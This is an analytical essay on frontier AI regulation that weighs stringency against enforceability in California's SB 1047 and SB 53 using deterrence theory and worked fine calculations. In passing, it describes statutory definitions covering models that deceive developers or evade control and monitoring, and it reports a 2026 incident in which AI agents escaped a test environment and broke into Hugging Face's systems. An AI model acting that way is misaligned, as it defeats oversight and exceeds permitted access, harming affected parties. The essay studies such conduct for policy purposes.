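# Severity versus enforceability in frontier AI rules

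## What the choice between strict and checkable rules involves

Frontier AI regulation applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to lower the chance that such a model contributes to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act.

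Anyone who drafts such a law has to decide how much to demand and how an authority will show that a company has fallen short. Here are two short rules:

> Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

> Publish your safety framework, and report listed incidents within 15 days.

California's legislature has passed bills with both strict and checkable rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care". SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models, and to report safety incidents.

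### What an official would need to know

An official in the attorney general's office who suspects a breach of the reasonable-care rule has to establish what danger the model posed, what the company knew about it, which precautions were available, and what a sensible developer would have done with the same information. The company holds most of the evidence. Some of what the official needs may not exist, because nobody can yet say with confidence how likely a given model is to help cause a disaster.

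*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists four considerations for courts: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other developers is the easiest for outsiders to make, but only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and if all of them are careless, none will look careless by comparison.

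The publication rule is far simpler to check, because the official only has to see whether the framework is on the company's website. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must address, so a reader can check for each one.

The reporting half is harder to check than it looks. An official can tell that a report is late only by also establishing when the company discovered the incident. If the company never files a report, the government has no record of the incident, so somebody has to learn of it some other way. The publication half has a similar gap. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, but outsiders can see only whether it has been published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having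 no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own commitments, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Particular requirements in a statute may therefore be checkable, but the whole statute seldom is.

### The basic terms

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also concede that the definition is too imprecise for regulators to use.

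SB 53 is precise because it counts compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The law covers a developer once it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, a cut-off known as a compute threshold. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote to advise the state, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. The law's duties involve the same compromise.

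SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Lawyers can dispute what "foreseeable" and "material" mean. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are numerical, but because the law exists to prevent such a disaster, officials can only estimate beforehand whether the harm would exceed them.

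Legal theorists call the reasonable-care command a standard and the publication command a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what someone did. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, both for the company deciding what to do and for the judge. When companies can cheaply find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to match it. Kaplow separates this distinction from how complicated a law is, so a rule can run to hundreds of pages. Below, a duty of care is an obligation to act as a reasonable company would, and a bright-line rule is one whose breach an official can establish from a few observable facts.

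Duties also differ in whether they apply before or after harm. Duties to publish a framework or to test a model before release apply before harm. Duties to pay damages apply afterward, as do most of SB 53's incident-reporting duties, since three of its four kinds of reportable event involve actual death, injury or damage. One law can include both kinds of duty. SB 1047 required developers to take care from before training began, but its main civil penalty applied only if a breach caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could seek an injunction earlier, but not that penalty.

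### Two meanings of "severity"

People who call a law "severe" may mean that it demands a lot or that it punishes heavily, and drafters set these separately. Stringency is how much a duty demands of the company. Penalty size is how heavily the company is punished for a proven breach. In deterrence theory, the study of how sanctions affect behaviour, penalty size is called severity and is considered alongside certainty, the probability that a breach leads to a sanction.

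In California, the two meanings of severity are easy to confuse because both stringency and maximum penalties fell from SB 1047 to SB 53. SB 1047 included a duty of care and required annual outside audits and the ability to shut the model down. It allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, roughly where the bill began to apply, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 has no general duty of care or mandatory audit, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

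The amendments to SB 53 show that legislators can change a rule's severity and its enforceability separately. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill lists the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the concessions to opponents. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The lower maximum reduces the fine a company can face for a proven breach. Removing the audits weakens every other duty in the law, whatever the fine, because fewer breaches are discovered.

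The enacted text separates stringency from penalty size even more clearly. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident (the statute's term for the events on its list) within 15 days, but the penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same reporting duty but faces no civil penalty under that clause for ignoring it.

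A company's expected cost from a breach is roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, but raising a fine does not make a breach easier to prove.

### Four rules on two scales

Enforceability is how readily an authority can detect a breach, prove it and impose an effective sanction. A stricter rule is not necessarily harder to enforce, and four examples are enough to show that stringency and enforceability vary separately.

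| Rule | What it costs the company | What proves a breach | Stringency | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against catastrophe | Whatever a reasonable developer would do, up to withholding the model | Expert evidence about risk, knowledge and available precautions | High | Low |
| Publish a safety framework | Writing and posting a document | Its absence from the website | Low | High |
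| Do not train above a set amount of compute without permission | Delaying or giving up the company's main activity | Records of chips and computing time | High | High, if inspectors can see the records |
| Report "deceptive" model behaviour | A short statement | Evidence about the model's conduct, the purpose of the test and the added risk | Low | Low |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a proposal close to the ban in the third row. Only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part. Few duties could be stricter for a company whose business is training models. Verifying compliance would still take work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with treaties, attributes much of the difficulty to a task common to many possible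 rules, identifying which models, code and data went into large-scale development and deployment. An inspector therefore needs access, but only has to establish what the company ran, not judge whether running it was reasonable.

The deception duty asks little of companies but is hard to enforce. A report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and a note on whether the model was in internal use. To show that a company wrongly failed to report, an official must prove that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

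In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the definition of a reportable incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. They found every element open to argument, especially the increase in risk. At a hearing in August a California official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

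Softening a duty does not automatically make it easier to enforce. A breach is hard to prove when it depends on a judgment about risk or motive, and this can be as true of a lenient duty as of a strict one.

Writing only strict bans on measurable acts has a drawback, because the measurable act is a proxy for the danger. Kaplow's article discusses the concern that rules can prohibit both too much and too little. A ban based on compute, for example, stops a harmless large model and allows a dangerous small one. Even when stringency is distinguished from enforceability, what an official can observe can still differ from what matters.

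### The two positions

Some argue that a duty whose breach can't be proved protects nobody and discredits the regulator. A company that expects never to lose a case has no legal reason to change its conduct, while conscientious developers, who need the rule least, will spend money on compliance anyway. If the authority sues and loses, every other company learns how little the duty means. The title of the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the case for restraint. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. It argues that disclosure, together with government power to verify what companies disclose, produces the evidence for better rules later. Brookings' *What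 is California’s AI safety law* sees a similar benefit in SB 53's yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports, which keep the state informed.

This camp is right that vague duties are expensive to enforce, but "unprovable" is too strong. Courts regularly decide negligence cases, which depend on whether someone took reasonable care. But they usually do so after an injury, when there is a victim, a known cause and earlier cases to compare. A duty to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has none of these, and will never have them if it works. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty of care that officials must enforce before any harm than against one that courts apply afterwards.

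The other camp argues that checkable duties measure paperwork rather than danger. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst writing for a technology trade group who says the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". A company that must follow its own framework is legally safest if it promises little in it. It can then comply on paper without delivering the safety gain lawmakers intended.

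Supporters of disclosure can answer that even a weak framework is public, so critics and competitors can read it and legislators can use it as a reason to go further. That depends on people reading the frameworks, on there being time to act, and on companies complying with the law. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Her remark is awkward for both camps, because making violations easy to prove doesn't help if nobody looks for them.

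Much of the disagreement comes down to two questions of fact. Does the thing that officials can observe move with the danger, so that a company which does well on paper is also safer? And do modest rules lead to stricter ones, or do they use up the political will to pass them? A drafter can hold different views on these for different risks, and need not choose one camp for a whole statute. In practice the work breaks down into a series of decisions:

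1. Estimate how far the rule will change what a company does, given the likely penalty and the chance of its ever being imposed.
2. Choose the kind of duty: care, disclosure, a ban, or some combination.
3. Test that choice against what happened when authorities enforced earlier technology laws.
4. Decide which companies and models to cover.
5. Word the duty so that a breach is recognisable, with incident reporting in California as the worked case.
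6. Arrange for someone to check compliance, and give them access.
7. Settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, including whether a company must prove safety before it acts.
8. If the rule starts out modest, decide how and when it will tighten.

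## Estimating whether a rule will change what a company does

Deterrence theory compares what a frontier developer would gain by breaking a rule, usually time or money, with what it would lose if an authority caught it. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about its inputs, particularly whether lawmakers deter more violations by raising the penalty or by raising the chance of imposing it.

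The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria, writing in 1764, favored making punishment more likely over making it harsher. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a survey of research on crime and punishment, quotes his view that the "certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression". The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought severity could make up for a lack of certainty, so a punishment should grow harsher as it becomes less likely.

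Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, turned these ideas into an economic model. People break the law, in this model, when they expect to get more out of it than they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker needed no theory of criminal character, and he meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, which makes it easy to apply to companies. In its simplest form:

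> A breach pays when the gain is larger than the probability of a sanction multiplied by the size of the penalty.

To deter a breach, a penalty must exceed the company's gain divided by the probability of a sanction. If a company would gain $10 million from a breach and runs a 20 percent risk of a sanction, the penalty has to exceed $50 million.

Economists often calculate fines from the harm an act does instead of the offender's gain. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and that the authorities detect 25 percent of the time. The right fine is $4,000, because the offender then expects to pay $1,000 and will go ahead only if the act is worth more than that. This formula suits activities that society wants to price, such as some kinds of pollution, but a lawmaker who wants every developer to obey should start from the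 gain.

### Why a small chance of a huge fine might be enough

In this formula, only the product of probability and penalty matters. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of raising a $4,000 fine to $10,000 and cutting the probability of detection from 25 percent to 10 percent. The offender still expects to lose $1,000, so deterrence stays the same, but the government needs fewer inspectors and prosecutors. It can keep raising the fine and lowering the probability until the fine reaches the most that the offender can pay. Becker concluded more generally that, if offenders care only about the expected loss, society does best with a probability close to zero and a penalty high enough to compensate. Fines make this attractive because they only transfer money and so cost society almost nothing, whereas police and courts are expensive.

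*An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) repeats another economist's summary of the proposition, "hang offenders with probability zero". For AI, this would mean a law with a huge fine and hardly any staff to enforce it.

Becker's conclusion depends on how offenders feel about risk. A risk-neutral offender treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. A risk-averse offender dislikes the gamble more, so a small chance of a huge fine is an even better deterrent. A risk-seeking offender prefers the gamble, so a rare but enormous fine is a weak deterrent, and the government does better to spend money on catching more people. Becker noticed that experienced judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred more than its severity, which in his model could be true only if offenders, on balance,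 liked risk.

In Becker's model, an offender responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity only if it is risk-seeking, which would be an odd thing to believe about most companies. That model lets the offender keep the proceeds even after being caught. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences* (Klick and Mungan, 2014) instead assumes that getting caught also costs the offender some share of the gain. The expected payoff is then the gain, minus the expected fine, minus the probability of being caught multiplied by the forfeited part of the gain. Raising the probability increases both the expected fine and the expected forfeiture, while raising the fine increases only the expected fine. Certainty can therefore matter more than severity even to a cautious offender. A developer is in this position if a regulator can make it withdraw a model that it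 released unlawfully.

The other objections to combining cheap enforcement with enormous penalties are more practical. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so increasing a penalty can make it less likely to be imposed. Dhami and al-Nowaihi add that offenders may go bankrupt before they pay, that courts sometimes punish the innocent, and that the public may find extreme penalties unfair. They also found that the argument for this approach holds under two of the leading alternatives to standard expected-utility theory, whose predictions people often violate in experiments. Courts and bankruptcy are therefore bigger problems for the approach than the psychology of offenders, and both are serious for AI law. A judge deciding whether a developer took "reasonable care" will hesitate longer if the answer could cost the company $10 billion.

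### What research on crime has found

Studies from the 1960s and 1970s are weaker evidence than they appear for Beccaria's view that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. They compared American states and found that crime was lower where a larger share of crimes led to prison, while the length of sentences made little difference. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that crime affects punishment as well as the reverse, and that errors in counting crimes can create the same pattern by themselves. A state that overcounts its crimes will appear to have both a high crime rate and a low rate of punishment, because researchers divide by the same count to calculate the chance of punishment.

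Newer studies look at sudden changes in the law or in policing, and Nagin singles out five on imprisonment. In a randomised trial, the threat of an imminent, short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one strike. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies followed young people past the age at which they move to adult courts and penalties rise sharply, and neither found a convincing drop in offending. Research on police numbers, which Durlauf and Nagin also review, consistently links a greater police presence with less crime.

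Nagin concludes that the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is much stronger than the evidence that severity does. Certainty depends on the probability that the police catch the offender, the probability that a court then convicts, and the probabilities at each later stage. The evidence for certainty concerns the first of these. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which is based on an earlier essay by Nagin, adds that there is no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely increases deterrence. One reason may be that an arrest already harms the offender, because friends, family and employers find out.

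Increasing severity has a poor record mainly where punishments were already long. Nagin thinks each additional year deters less than the one before, so an increase from a low starting point may still deter a good deal. He also stresses that the consequences of getting caught have to be "sufficiently costly". The people who paid their court fines did so because jail was both likely and unpleasant. Research on 25-year sentences is therefore little help in deciding whether a legislature should raise a $1 million fine on a company worth billions.

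### Whether this carries over to companies

Deterrence theory should fit companies better than it fits burglars, because companies keep accounts and employ lawyers to estimate legal risk. But a company cannot go to prison, an investigation may do it little harm if nobody hears of it, and the manager who decides to break a rule may have changed jobs before any fine is imposed.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review that pools results from earlier studies, is the broadest attempt to find out what works. They searched 41 databases and other sources, found 265 eligible studies and grouped them by type of intervention, such as new laws, punishments or inspections. Of the 25 average effects they could calculate, 16 pointed towards deterrence, only four were statistically significant, and none was strong.

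The results for punishment on its own are especially weak. Across ten studies that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was 0.083, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and could be due to chance. The two studies that followed companies over time found a slightly negative relationship. Among companies, inspections and other regulatory activity had a large deterrent effect in eight studies that compared groups but a slight negative one in eighteen that measured correlations. Combining several kinds of sanction was the only approach with a consistent effect on both companies and individuals, and that effect was small. A follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), drew on 80 effects from 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single strategy that significantly deterred companies, though again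 not across all types of study.

Simpson and colleagues reasonably call their findings inconclusive. Most of their averages came from fewer than ten studies, and the less rigorous designs tended to show larger effects, so the modest deterrence they found may be overstated. But a weak average across price-fixing, pollution and workplace safety could easily hide some rules that work well and others that do nothing.

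Workplace safety offers better evidence, because inspectors choose some of their visits at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected California firms with 409 similar uninspected firms, using records from 1996 to 2006. All were single-site businesses in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more than at the comparison firms, though the true figure could plausibly be as small as 2 percent or as large as 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

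The inspections were random, but the comparison was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not know which firms had been on the list but not selected and had to find matching firms themselves. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate. A later study of randomly allocated federal inspections, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), also found that inspections reduced injuries. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9 percent, and the study found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

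These studies support the idea that companies behave better when somebody checks on them. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from fear of a fine and how much comes from inspectors pointing out problems, such as a missing guardrail. The distinction matters for AI because a regulator with no expertise in it could offer developers only the threat of a fine.

Publicity may deter violations more than inspections do. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about firms whose penalties passed a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise alike, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could treat the publicity as close to random and measure its effect on other firms. According to Duke University's Sanford School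 of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a firm named in a press release went on to commit 73 percent fewer violations, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

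In a 2017 draft with the same title, Johnson found that publicity led firms to improve where unions were strong but not where they were weak, which suggests that managers feared what their workers would do with the news. Frontier developers rarely deal with unions, but they depend on researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. Those researchers may have similar leverage, though this is a guess based on a study of ordinary workplaces. Johnson's draft also cites an earlier study of pollution inspections, by Shimshack and Ward, in which inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants. Catching a violation may therefore not be enough to change what other companies do unless it leads to a penalty.

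### When the harm is larger than the company

Polinsky and Shavell treat an offender's wealth as the natural upper limit on a fine. Wealth limits damages in the same way, and lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. This limit matters more for AI catastrophes than for almost anything else regulators deal with.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has assets of $50 billion and a model that might cause $1 trillion in damage. A $200 million precaution would lower the chance of that damage by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society, so the developer ought to take it. But it is worth only $50 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its $50 billion in assets. A developer that looks only at its own money will therefore skip the precaution, even if it is certain that a court would hold it liable for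 all the damage. Raising the damages to $10 trillion would not change this decision, because the developer could still lose only $50 billion.

The usual remedy is to penalise the missing precaution, whether or not a disaster follows. The penalty then only has to exceed the $200 million the developer saved, divided by the probability of a sanction. In Polinsky and Shavell's smaller example, a $700 precaution would prevent the harm and detection is 25 percent likely, so any fine above $2,800 is enough to make people take it. But the authority has to know which precaution was appropriate and whether the company took it, whereas liability for harm requires it to establish only the harm. The judgment-proof problem therefore gives lawmakers a reason to adopt duties that apply before any harm, even though breaches of those duties are harder to prove.

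The threat of prison can also deter managers when their company has no money left to pay fines. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, imprisonment makes sense only once fines have reached their maximum, because prisons are expensive to run.

### A worked example: skipping a month of tests

The following figures are invented to show how the parts fit together. A developer can release a model a month early and gain $200 million by skipping safety work that the law requires. One version of the law imposes a checkable duty to complete a listed set of tests and keep the records. The other requires reasonable care before release. Each probability in the table assumes that the previous step has happened.

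| Step | Checkable duty | Vague duty |
|---|---|---|
| Authority detects the breach | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Authority pursues it | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Authority proves it | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Courts uphold the sanction | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **All four** | **0.16** | **0.0135** |
| **Fine that cancels the gain** | **$1.25 billion** | **about $14.8 billion** |

Even under the vague duty, the authority has roughly a one-in-three chance at each of the first three steps. But the probabilities multiply, so the fine needed under the vague duty is almost twelve times as large. A leading developer could pay a $1.25 billion fine, though it would be painful, but a $14.8 billion fine would bankrupt many companies. The example assumes that companies pay whatever a court orders.

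The table also shows that better detection alone cannot make up for a duty that is hard to prove in court. If the law adds inspections that raise the chance of detection to 0.9 under either duty, the fine needed for deterrence drops to about $694 million for the checkable duty and about $4.9 billion for the vague one. The fine for the vague duty is much lower than before but still very large, because the authority would still lose most of the cases it starts.

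The expected penalty is the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size, so a very low value for either one weakens deterrence. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a developer caught and punished every time for this $200 million breach would still come out $199 million ahead. At the checkable duty's probability of 0.16, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $160,000. The European Union's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales, which would deter this breach only if the chance of a sanction were above two-thirds.

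Klick and Mungan's point about forfeiture helps only modestly here. If the authority could also take back the whole $200 million gain once it proved the breach, the necessary fine would fall by exactly that amount, to $1.05 billion for the checkable duty and about $14.6 billion for the vague one. Forfeiture alone wipes out the gain when a sanction is certain, so no fine is necessary, but it barely matters when a sanction is unlikely.

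Losses that no statute imposes could change the sums. If a proven breach drove away customers or staff worth $1 billion to the developer, the checkable duty would need a fine of only $250 million. A lawmaker who relies on such losses has to make sure that breaches become public, and even then cannot control how customers react.

Fines with a low cap can still deter breaches of some duties, because the gain from a breach depends on what the duty requires. If writing and posting a safety framework costs $500,000, and anyone can see when it is missing, a $1 million fine is enough as long as the authority imposes it more than half the time. A fine that small would not deter a developer from breaching a duty that costs it a month of sales.

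### A worked example: a modest rule against a strict one

Deterrence determines how many companies obey a rule, and a lawmaker also needs to know how much good obedience does. A rough estimate is:

> Risk reduction = reduction if everyone obeys × share who obey.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a modest rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent if every developer followed it, and that 95 percent do. The risk then falls by 9.5 percent. A strict rule would cut the risk by 60 percent with full compliance, but it is costly to follow and hard to enforce, so only 10 percent of developers obey and the risk falls by 6 percent. The modest rule is better, although the strict one would be six times as effective if everyone followed it.

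The strict rule overtakes the modest one when compliance with it reaches 9.5 divided by 60, or about 16 percent, which a slightly bigger budget for the regulator might achieve. That break-even point also depends on how much the modest rule reduces risk, which supporters and critics of disclosure dispute. It falls to 3.2 percent if publishing safety frameworks reduces risk by only 2 percent, and rises to almost 32 percent if publication reduces risk by 20 percent.

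The formula treats all developers as equally dangerous, so it overstates the effect of any rule that careful developers follow and careless ones ignore. Suppose four of five developers obey the modest rule, and the fifth ignores it and creates 60 percent of the total risk. Compliance is then 80 percent by head count but 40 percent when weighted by risk, and the modest rule's 10 percent effect shrinks to 4 percent. With so few companies at the frontier, "10 percent obey" cannot literally be a head count, and it makes more sense as the share of risk that comes from developers who obey.

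A developer under a strict duty might do half of what the law intends, out of caution or because its staff insist, so a strict rule could have some effect even if nobody fully complies. The example leaves out partial compliance, so it probably understates a strict rule's effect.

### Which of these numbers anyone knows for AI

The maximum penalty is the only input a drafter can look up, because it is in the statute. The developer knows best what it would gain from a breach. An outsider could make a reasonable guess from the developer's monthly revenue, but the guess would miss the value of beating a rival to market.

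The four probabilities are harder to estimate. A regulator can count the cases it has opened and won, but the chance of detection also depends on the breaches it never heard about. Frontier AI law is too new to have much of a record even of the cases, and the existing evidence is anecdotal. The California official's view of the Hugging Face incident is one observation about one duty, so it can't support a probability.

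California also lacks a reliable figure for the share of developers who comply, as Bauer-Kahan's remark at the August hearing implied. Someone could measure compliance with the duties to publish by checking every covered developer's website in an afternoon. Measuring whether developers follow what they have published would require access to the companies.

The hardest input to estimate is how much a rule would reduce risk if every company obeyed it. Levine and colleagues could count injuries before and after an inspection because Californian workplaces have thousands of them. AI catastrophes are meant never to happen, so a researcher would have to measure a proxy, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request in testing, and then argue that the proxy rises and falls with catastrophic risk. The 9 percent fall in injuries after workplace inspections can't be used to estimate how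 much inspecting an AI company would reduce that risk.

The break-even figures are therefore more useful than an estimate made by multiplying guesses. It would be a mistake to trust such an estimate, but a lawmaker may be able to judge whether a rule could break even. Nobody knows what share of developers would obey a given strict duty, but someone drafting one can ask whether compliance could plausibly reach 16 percent, and what regulator's budget, fine and wording that would require.

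## Choosing what kind of duty to impose

In the example of the skipped month of tests, the vague duty needed a fine almost twelve times as large because the authority would so rarely win. How often an authority wins depends largely on the kind of duty lawmakers choose. They can make a developer pay for harm after it happens, or require it to take care beforehand. They can set a target the model must meet, prescribe a particular practice, make the company run its own process for managing risk, or ask only for information. Most statutes mix several of these.

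The table gives one frontier AI example of each. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The times are rough judgments about the work involved, because courts have ruled on few such duties in cases against frontier developers.

| Duty | Frontier AI example | What proves a breach | Who holds the evidence | Rough time to prove it |
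|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Pay for the damage when a model helps someone attack a hospital network | The damage, the model's part in it and, if the law requires fault, carelessness | Victims (the damage); the developer (usage logs) | Years, starting after the harm |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care before release | Expert evidence on risk, knowledge and available precautions | Mostly the developer | Years |
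| Performance target | The model must refuse 99 percent of a set list of weapons requests | Results of an agreed test | Anyone with access to the model as customers use it | Weeks, or longer if the company disputes the test |
| Required practice | Keep model weights encrypted and log every access | An inspection that finds the practice missing | The developer, but an inspector can see it | Days or weeks |
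| Required management process | Assess risks, assign responsibility, and write and follow a safety framework | A missing plan, or internal records showing that staff ignored it | The developer | Days for a missing plan, months or years for an ignored one |
| Disclosure | Publish the framework | Its absence from the website, or internal records showing that it is false | The public (absence); the developer (falsehood) | An hour for absence, months or years for falsehood |

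The developer holds at least some of the evidence for every duty in the table, so none of them is self-enforcing. Even the two duties that are easiest to check are partly hard to check, because proving that a company ignored or misdescribed its own framework takes nearly as long as proving carelessness.

Slow proof is a bigger problem for AI than for most products because a developer may replace a model within a year. A judgment that comes after three years can punish the company but can't keep that model off the market.

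### Waiting for harm or acting before it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that whether liability or regulation controls a risk better depends on whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought liability suited the ordinary accidents that reach tort courts, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also needed regulation.

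The four factors do not all favour the same kind of duty for frontier AI. Developers know far more than officials about their models, which favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to avoid it. Ability to pay favours regulation, because a frontier developer could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this situation.

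The low chance of a lawsuit also favours regulation. If a model helped an attacker make a pathogen, the victims would have to find out that the attacker had used it, and then show that it made a difference, even though the attacker might have succeeded with textbooks or a rival's model.

Liability costs less to run than regulation. Officials check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas courts consider negligence only after harm (Shavell 2012). If developers release ten models a year and one causes serious harm every five years, a regulator examines fifty models for every one that a court examines. Courts can therefore examine each case much more closely. But in a catastrophe, that examination comes too late to prevent the harm. Liability is more useful against smaller harms, such as a fraud or a hospital outage, and those cases might in time give judges the precedents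 on reasonable care that they now lack.

Lawmakers can use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither reduces risk enough by itself, because the regulator knows too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and that using both is generally better. A drafter then has to decide whether obeying the regulation counts as a defence in court. If it is a complete defence, liability no longer pushes companies to take precautions that the regulator failed to think of, which was the main reason for having liability as well.

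### When it pays to write the rule in advance

Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so Kaplow's analysis favours them where the same question will come up often. In an invented example, a detailed rule on testing costs $20 million to research and write, and $100,000 to apply in each dispute. A reasonable-care standard costs $1 million to write and $2 million per dispute, mostly for experts and lawyers. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than ten disputes.

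Tax authorities see more than ten disputes in a morning. A regulator with a handful of frontier developers might need a decade to see ten, and testing methods would change long before then. If officials have to rewrite the rule every two years, it recovers its cost only if ten disputes arise in each two-year period. On cost alone, frontier AI therefore seems better suited to standards than to rules.

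The sum leaves out the money developers spend working out what a standard requires. Developers also know their own costs better than the regulator does, so under a standard they can argue that a precaution was unreasonably expensive, and officials will struggle to contradict them. Once a rule is in force, that argument no longer helps them, although they will make it while officials are writing the rule.

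Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also want lawmakers to start with general duties, which they call principles. Developers would have to follow high-level principles of safe development, along with a few rules where practice is already settled. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how companies interpret the principles, and governments would urgently build expertise. Over time, rules would replace more of the principles.

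They list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Several are hard to dispute, for example that many safety practices are new and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The weakest is probably that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, since an agency with two AI specialists may be bad at both.

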